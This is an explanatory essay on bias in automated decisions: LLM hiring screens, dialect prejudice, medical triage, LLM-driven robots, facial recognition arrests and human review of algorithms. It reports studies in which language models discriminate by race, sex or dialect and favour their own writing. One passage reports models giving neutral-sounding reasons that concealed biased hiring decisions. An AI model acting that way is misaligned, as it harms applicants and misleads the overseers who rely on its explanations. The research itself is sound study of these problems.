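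Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found implicit bias in GPT-4, which looked unbiased on three standard benchmarks. Their method resembles the Implicit Association Test, which measures people's associations by how quickly they pair words. The model is given two names, such as John and Sara, and matches them with words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), most of the models that passed explicit tests of bias still matched the words along stereotyped lines. When a follow-up question invited ChatGPT to reconsider, it immediately pointed out the bias in its own list. The model can produce both the stereotype and the criticism of it, depending on the prompt. Tests that ask for decisions provide stronger evidence, though, because sorting words is very different from rejecting an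 applicant.

Post-training can also add bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the hiring decisions of ten models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. It also made their decisions more alike. Systemic exclusion, in which every model rejects an applicant, rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of demographic groups.

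The researchers think the models agree mainly because they respond to the same skills and degree subjects, which is what an employer would want. But agreement also makes it much harder for an applicant to escape a mistake the models share. If ten employers each reject 60% of applicants independently, only 0.6% of applicants are rejected by all ten. That figure rises to 60% if the employers use models that agree completely.

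### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect can suggest a writer's race even when a text contains no name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They gave language models short texts, such as tweets, in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like. In one version of the test, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

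The models were more likely to associate the African American English texts with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy", and they suggested less prestigious jobs for the writers. Yet when the prompt mentioned race openly, the descriptions were comparatively positive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that this contrast was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training had improved what the models wrote about Black people but had not removed their prejudice against African American English.

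Language models' prejudice against African American English may come partly from how developers select and rate text. Filters that clean the training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, also tend to give text in the dialect lower scores.

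In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The tweets came in 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, one in dialect and one in standard language. Given one tweet at a time, the models rated the standard version as more articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences, a moderate effect. Most gaps grew when the models were shown both tweets side by side, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is also asking it to compare them side by side.

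Labeling each tweet with its dialect widened the side-by-side gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that mentioning race openly produced a kinder description. The two results may be compatible, because asking a general question about Black people differs from labeling a particular tweet. Tweets are far more informal than job applications, so the effect on a cover letter could be smaller. All three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the dialect tests on models released in 2026.

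### The same résumé under another name

Researchers have long tested human recruiters by sending out matching applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed that experiment's design with 14 language models in place of the recruiters. Each model read the basic details of a real job posting and an invented candidate's profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. It then judged an identical profile with a name from the other group. The researchers made 24,024 such comparisons per model for race and 48,048 for sex, with 13 of the models completing the second test. Some of the results, in percentage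 points, were these:

| Model | Lead of white over Black names | Lead of men over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, closely matched the human recruiters. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and four showed no clear gap between Black and white names. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

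Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality as the methods matured. The results fit this account, but the study tested only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo, and did not compare any model before and after post-training. A preference for Black or female applicants is still disparate treatment, since it denies someone else an interview because of their race or sex.

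The gap between groups also understates how often a name matters. In 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, changing the name changed Llama 3.1 8B's decision about whether to interview the applicant. The model favored the profile with the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the one with the white name in about 1,460, so most of the changes cancelled out in the group average.

Keita and colleagues found a sex bias in the opposite direction, in favor of men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98%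 to 2.82%.

But the versions also differed in wording. A man might be a "technical lead" where the woman was a "people manager", and a recruiter could reasonably expect those jobs to pay differently. The researchers therefore varied the wording and the identity details separately on 300 résumés with four of the models. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, and where that effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

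The studies may disagree partly because they test different outputs. A salary estimate can draw on text about what men and women earn, while a decision to interview is closer to the questions on which developers train models not to discriminate. The effects of race and gender can also combine in unexpected ways. A 2025 study by An and colleagues, reviewed by Keita and colleagues, found that a GPT model scoring about 361,000 résumés favoured women but gave lower scores to Black men.

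*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models scored women higher than men in a Japanese corporate setting, in finance and healthcare. The models inferred the applicant's sex mainly from the name, and explicitly instructing them to disregard name and gender did not remove the preference.

### The newest models and the problem of noise

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two models that OpenAI released in 2026, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. They added one line to each of 572 CVs, either a name or a statement such as "Gender: Female", and had the models assess the CV against a job description on seven criteria. They then combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Sex, ethnicity and region of origin had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or ranks.

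The models also gave the same CV different scores on different runs. The researchers ran the unchanged CVs seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score. On average, 30% of the places differed for GPT-6 Luna and 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An applicant near the cut-off could therefore be rejected by chance. Adding a name or a group to the CVs changed the shortlists about as much as running the model again, or less.

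Such noise also makes a small bias hard to find. GPT-6 Luna's score for an unchanged CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If each version gets one score, the uncertainty in the average difference between two groups is about

$$1.96 \times \frac{4.1 \times \sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{572}} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

so a smaller bias would look like chance. JEV, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text, varied much less between runs. It did show significant differences between groups, though none above 0.37 points.

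A model that treats groups equally can still be poor at screening CVs. On a separate set of CVs with recorded judgements of suitability, the area under the curve was 0.65 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.64 for GPT-6.1 Sol, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold the researchers tuned for it, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 54% of the suitable matches.

### Why a clean test can mislead

An employer's screening agent usually gets more information than a CV and a short instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias in simple tests when told not to discriminate. When they added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview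 rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, although the prompts still warned against discrimination. Any gap favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates.

The cut-off may explain part of this. Suppose that a model's impressions of applicants follow a normal distribution, and that a certain name raises the impression by 0.2 standard deviations. The effect on the acceptance rate then depends on how selective the model is:

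| Acceptance rate without the name's effect | With it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| 10% | 14.0% | 4.0 points |

A lenient test can hide a preference that affects results once the employer becomes selective. This doesn't explain why a description of company culture changes the results. Such descriptions often praise diversity, and a model might treat that praise as an instruction, but the experiments don't establish that.

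Removing names from résumés is not enough to prevent racial bias. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models' decisions changed with the college. A college also signals prestige and region, but the difference in decisions shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions, so a manager reading the explanations would not have noticed the bias.

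Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on models released in 2026. Ul Haq and colleagues used job descriptions but included no information about company culture and no instruction to accept only the best tenth, so their result does not show that the newer models would pass these tests.

Question-and-answer benchmarks such as BBQ are even further from a real hiring process. A BBQ question might state that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and ask who the secretary was. The right answer is "unknown". In another version, the text adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so the answer is the man. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) explains that a model that always declined to give a definite answer could appear unbiased without being so.

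A screening agent asked for a shortlist has to choose between applicants who may be almost equally good, and a weak association can then determine who gets through. The agent cannot answer "unknown", as a model can on BBQ. BBQ's questions also make the stereotype easy to recognise, whereas a résumé mentions the applicant's sex or background only in passing. A good score on BBQ is therefore little evidence of how the same model will rank applications.

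### Applicants who write without a model

Models can also favour a style of writing, whoever the applicant is. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. They had language models produce new versions, then tested whether each model favoured its own version over the original. Self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% for the major models, after controls for content quality. These figures seem to be margins of preference rather than the share of comparisons a model's own version won, because the study also counts 28% for DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o as self-preference, which would be a minority of wins.

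In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If applicants with human-written résumés had a 20% chance, those who used the model would have had about a 25% to 32% chance. The disadvantage for human-written résumés was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Comparing error rates by race or sex might not reveal this disadvantage, because people of every race and sex write their own résumés.

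In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when every applicant uses a model. Eleven models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12. DeepSeek V4 Flash still gave its own letters an extra 0.22, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own.

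These effects are small compared with the 2.25 points that separated strong from moderate candidates on their CVs alone, but they can matter in a close competition. In the least favourable pairing of writers, about two of 25 strong candidates lost out because of the model that wrote their letter. The two small models that applicants could run free on a laptop came last, so people who cannot pay for a better one may be at a disadvantage.

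The evaluators mostly rewarded measurable features of style, such as readability and how closely the letter matched the job advertisement. The study confirms that some newer models favour their own writing over that of other models. But it included no letters written by people, so the larger penalty for unaided applicants has yet to be tested on these newer models.

### The same patient with another description

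*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. They wrote each case in 32 versions, changing the patient's social or demographic description but not the clinical facts. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six per model for each version of each case.

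Nine language models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when a case was labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They were also more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients described as having a high income than for those with a low or middle income. All nine models showed these patterns.

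It is harder to tell who is harmed here than in hiring, because faster care may help a patient while an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure one. Neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found, although a doctor might sometimes have good reason to treat a homeless patient differently, for example because that person has nowhere to recover. The comparison shows that the patient's description changed the advice, but not which version of the advice was right.

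The direction of the bias varies with the model and the clinical task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients but less need for pain medication for women. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients in triage better than conventional machine learning did, but also reported biases across combinations of sex and race. So a hospital could gain accuracy overall and still treat some patients worse. No one seems to have repeated the large experiment by Omar and colleagues on models released in 2026.

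### Robots directed by language models

Some robots use a language model to choose what to do. The model receives a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and gives each action a probability. In the simplest version, the robot takes the most probable one:

$$\text{action} = \arg\max_{l}\; p(l \mid i)$$

where *i* is the description and *l* the wording of an action.

An earlier study by Hundt and colleagues tested a robot program that used CLIP, a model that matches images with words. The program identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people, and chose women as "doctors" less often than it chose men. The experiment was a simulation using photographs of faces, so no physical robot acted on a person.

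Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested everyday decisions, such as how far a robot should stand from someone or whom it should ask for help. Their discrimination tests used only text. They inserted descriptions such as "a blind person" into prompts and measured the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B assigned to each action.

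GPT-3.5 chose "low" trust for people described as blind, mute or paralysed. When choosing whom to ask to carry a heavy box, it nearly always picked a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability, and it showed a similar preference for help with cooking dinner. Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 70% to rating Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern people as a high security risk. Both models were more likely to give low rescue priority to several socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people.

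Mistral 7B was also more likely to predict a dirty room for a "Gypsy" than for a "Romani" person. The two words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. The model had learned to associate dirtiness with the word itself as well as with the group.

Some of the differences were small, but a robot that always takes the most probable action can turn a small difference into opposite treatment. Mistral 7B gave "low trust" a probability of about 35% for almost everyone. Because there were three options, a slight change made "low" the most probable for some people, including those described as Black or nonspeaking, and another option the most probable for others.

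Newer tests cover vehicles and navigation, though still without a robot moving among people. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) had a model choose routes through a mapped building and reported that personal details in the request, such as age and ethnicity, could affect the choice. In the benchmark by Yoldas and colleagues, most models told a car to stop for nearly every pedestrian, but Qwen-3's median stopping rate was about 70%. Its rate fell to 10% for a pedestrian described as "paralysed", and every other model also stopped less often for that pedestrian. The car's planner received the description in words, whereas a vehicle on a real street would have to infer the disability from its sensors. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often the prejudice would affect braking.

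## Whether human review catches the errors

Organisations often answer criticism of unequal errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. British police chiefs used that argument when they restored the lower threshold for face searches. The argument holds only if the reviewer can tell a wrong result from a right one and acts accordingly. Arrests after face matches are a useful test of this, because several people handle a match before officers arrest anyone.

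### From candidate list to arrest

In a British face search, investigators receive only the matches that an operator has verified, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. They then decide what else to check and whether to make an arrest. Investigators in the United States often also need a judge to sign a warrant.

Several people can stop a false match in a police face recognition search. The investigator can decide that the picture is too poor to search with, and the operator can reject the whole list of candidates. The officer in charge can find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime. A judge can refuse the warrant, and the interviewer can compare the suspect with the picture.

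Catching errors depends largely on the operator, who has to reject many of the lists of possible matches that the system returns. In the year to March 2026, 74% of police searches returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Far fewer searches seem to find the right person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24, or 2%. The two figures cover different forces, years and databases, so they give only a rough idea of how many lists an operator must reject.

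Suppose that 740 of 1,000 searches return a list of candidates, and that 20 of those lists contain the right person. An operator who correctly accepts all 20, and wrongly accepts a stranger from 1% of the other 720 lists, will pass on 20 culprits and about 7 innocent people. At an error rate of 3%, the operator will pass on about 22 innocent people, more than the number of culprits.

Experiments give little reason to expect human reviewers to make few mistakes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked participants to find a person among the candidates that passport software had selected. Participants made errors in over 50% of searches for adults and over 60% of searches for children, including overlooking the right face and choosing a wrong one. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

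### Why a lookalike is hard to rule out

When the right person is not in the database, some stranger still comes top, and a larger database makes it likelier that this stranger also scores above the threshold. If a random stranger has a chance *q* of scoring that high, and the database holds *N* strangers, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If each face in a database has a one in 10 million chance of being wrongly returned as a match, a search for someone who isn't in the database would still return at least one person 1.8% of the time with 180,000 faces and 85% of the time with 19 million. This calculation assumes that the faces are independent and equally likely to match, which isn't true of real faces. A larger database also makes the closest match among strangers look more like the person being searched for, because there are more faces to choose from.

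Showing the face to a witness adds little evidence, because the software chose this person for looking like the culprit. Suppose a candidate has a 25% chance of being the culprit, and the witness would recognise the real culprit 80% of the time. If the witness would also pick out an innocent lookalike half the time, a "yes" raises the chance of guilt only to 35%. If the witness would make that mistake only 5% of the time, a "yes" would raise it to 84%.

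An officer who compares the two pictures has the same difficulty. Evidence unrelated to appearance is much stronger. If 80% of culprits but only 1% of innocent candidates had a phone near the scene, finding that a candidate's phone was there would raise the chance of guilt to 96%. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes a murder in a Coventry nightclub where a facial recognition search led police to a man whose clothing had the victim's blood on it. The blood confirmed the match independently of his appearance, which a second look at his face could not have done.

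Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. After a face search returned his old driving licence photograph, they showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. This was a weak check because the contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the shop's video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone just because a witness picked them from a photo lineup that followed directly from a face search.

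### Three arrests

In January 2026, local police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, recounts that Choudhury had been working at the time and had never visited Milton Keynes. He waited ten hours in a cell for Thames Valley Police officers to question him. They showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man, and laughed about the lack of resemblance.

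Choudhury was in the database because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They photographed him and released him without charge, but kept the photograph.

Thames Valley Police later wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. But the officers were judging the same resemblance the software had found, and apparently judged it poorly. They could have tested the match by calling Choudhury's employer.

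A detective's review failed to catch a false face recognition match that sent Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, to jail for over five months, the Fargo news outlet InForum reported in March 2026. A woman had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and the software linked the footage to Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. The detective looked at her driving licence photograph and social media pictures and wrote that her features, build and hair matched. The police checked only her appearance before they sought her arrest, and officers arrested her in July 2025. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the withdrawals.

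Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected Richard Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, Dillon told them he had been over 300 miles away, but they treated a facial recognition match as the key evidence against his alibi. He was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, writes that police treated candidate matches as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate.

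These cases cannot show whether wrongful arrests fall more heavily on one group. CBS News counts over a dozen in the United States in recent years, but those are only the ones that came to light, often through a lawyer. Comparing groups would require knowing how many people in each group police investigated after a match and how many of those were innocent. Wilding also points out that people may never learn that a face search made them a suspect. In one British case, South Wales Police wrongly arrested a Black man who was 32nd on the list of candidates. The operator or the investigator had to pass over 31 faces that the software rated more similar, so the ranking alone cannot explain that arrest.

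### What the inspectors found

The British government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine these searches and check whether the algorithm's bias had affected people. A minister had assured Parliament that a match is "only ever one piece of intelligence", as Parallel Parliament records. Police use "intelligence" to mean information that guides an enquiry, as opposed to evidence that can justify an arrest.

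The inspectorate's report of November 2026 found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored pictures. In further passages quoted by Bot Mutiny, the inspectors reported that in a small number of cases, officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the results less reliable. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

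The qualification "a small number of cases" matters, because most officers may well have handled their matches properly. But Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police do not log all their searches, and nobody can review the unlogged ones.

Corroborating a match takes ordinary detective work, which many police forces do poorly. By September 2026 the inspectorate had rated 13 forces on how they investigate crime, and found none good, four adequate, seven requiring improvement and two inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). That summer the data protection regulator audited five forces' use of face recognition. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the audit found weaker compliance for searches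 of stored pictures than for live cameras. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that it also found gaps in staff training and senior oversight.

Forces are also under pressure to search more. In 2025 the inspectorate itself urged them to "fully exploit" the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice.

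### Experiments with wrong advice

The officers who trusted a match over an alibi showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure this bias in experiments because they know which advice is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones rated 46% correctly.

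Showing reviewers a model's reasons may do little to help them catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American clinicians on written cases. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Their accuracy fell from 73% without AI to about 62%. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had supposedly used could have exposed the error, but it did not significantly improve accuracy.

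In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label with an earlier verdict, "same person" or "different people". The label moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether it supposedly came from a computer or a human. The volunteers were no worse at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they needed less evidence to agree with the label. An operator who sees a face already marked as a possible match may also need less evidence to accept it.

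### When the advice discriminates

People might also accept a machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received advice about which teacher's contract a school should end. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm no more than a human expert. But in the second, they followed negative advice more often when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

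The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a discriminatory algorithm. The publicity may have made the civil servants more cautious, or they may differ from the general public. By contrast, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found a difference by defendants' race when 554 online participants forecast defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The score raised their forecasts more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

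Hiring experiments have produced larger effects. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified job candidates. They chose candidates of every race at equal rates when they worked without AI or with an AI that had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the experiment closest to real oversight. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated by gender or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the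 fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

Even careful reviewers can miss discriminatory errors. An alibi can expose a false face match in a single case, but a reviewer who sees only one woman's application can't compare it with an identical one from a man. People who rate a language model's answers have the same problem.

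Overruling a system more often does not by itself correct its discriminatory errors. Suppose a system recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, and a reviewer who cannot tell which decisions are unfair reverses one in ten at random. The rates become 58% and 42%, so the gap narrows only from 20 points to 16, and some of the reversals replace good decisions with bad ones.

### People without a machine

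The alternative to an automated system is often an official who also makes errors. In South Wales, police officers can photograph someone with a phone and run a face search on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with 11% of those arrested and about 7% of residents. The officers chose whom to scan before any software compared a face. The figures come from only 271 scans and do not show how many were unjustified, but they are a reason not to treat human choice as a neutral baseline.

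*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates how often New York City judges released Black and white defendants who posed the same risk. It attributes two thirds of the racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of such defendants, and the rest to differences in risk.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used about 750,000 bail decisions from the same city to test whether an algorithm would do better than judges. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the researchers made use of the fact that defendants are assigned to lenient and strict judges more or less by chance. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compared the result with that of stricter judges who had jailed equally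 many.

In the simulation, the algorithm cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. When the researchers required it to release every racial group at the same rate, it still cut missed appearances by about 23%. Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants, since judges had released almost half of those the algorithm placed in the top 1% of risk.

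No judge in that study used the algorithm, and part of the gain may disappear once people can overrule an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

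*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge was shown a risk score in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the score on its own would have done worse than the judge. This result is less favourable to the algorithm than the one from New York, but both can be right because the Wisconsin score was simpler. Neither people nor algorithms are better in general, so an organisation would have to compare its own staff with its own system.

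### Where review helped

Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of their work. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often a report led to an investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better, but the workers said in interviews that they considered the whole situation and allowed for what the score left out.

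A technical fault at the same hotline caused the system to calculate some scores wrongly for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The judges who improved on the bail algorithm likewise made more use of relevant information that it lacked. Doctors at the hospital whose algorithm predicted cost also had information about their patients but corrected little of the disparity, so having the information is evidently not enough.

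Accuracy also depends on the reviewer's skill. In the passport experiment, ordinary officers did no better than students despite their daily practice, while specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) tested people and software separately on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging the ratings of two examiners. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's ratings, so the two made different mistakes, and averaging could cancel some of them. A police operator who starts from the software's ranking loses part of that benefit.

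An organisation can avoid this by hiding the model's output from reviewers, as Britain's welfare department does with the fraud score for Universal Credit advances. The department also sends reviewers some low-risk requests, so being selected for review is weaker grounds for suspicion than a visible high score would be.

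## What an error does to the person and how it can be contested

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reviewed the applications that a risk model flagged, but they failed to catch errors that led families to lose their homes and sometimes custody of their children. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. Most had low incomes, and a disproportionate number came from ethnic minorities. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

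### From a flag to a debt

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to the money. In 2013 the tax office, which ran the scheme, introduced a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as scoring applications by their risk of being inaccurate. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores as a result. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

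The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who had to review them without knowing why the model had picked them. The tax office could then stop the payments and demand back what the parent had already received. Some parents who asked for their files got pages with most of the text blacked out.

Children of one affected mother brought a case in The Hague that shows how the debts grew. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the tax office reclaimed large amounts of childcare benefit from her in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. It collected part of the money by withholding other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance. These deductions accumulated alongside new demands, and the court described a snowball effect that left the family in serious financial distress.

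In November 2026, the court held the state liable to the children as well as to their mother. The rules on childcare benefit protect only the parent who applies, so breaking them did not by itself make the state liable to the children. But the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges governments to weigh children's interests in their decisions, and the tax office could have foreseen what eight years of clawbacks would do to the family income the children depended on. The court has yet to set the damages. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not cover all the children of affected parents.

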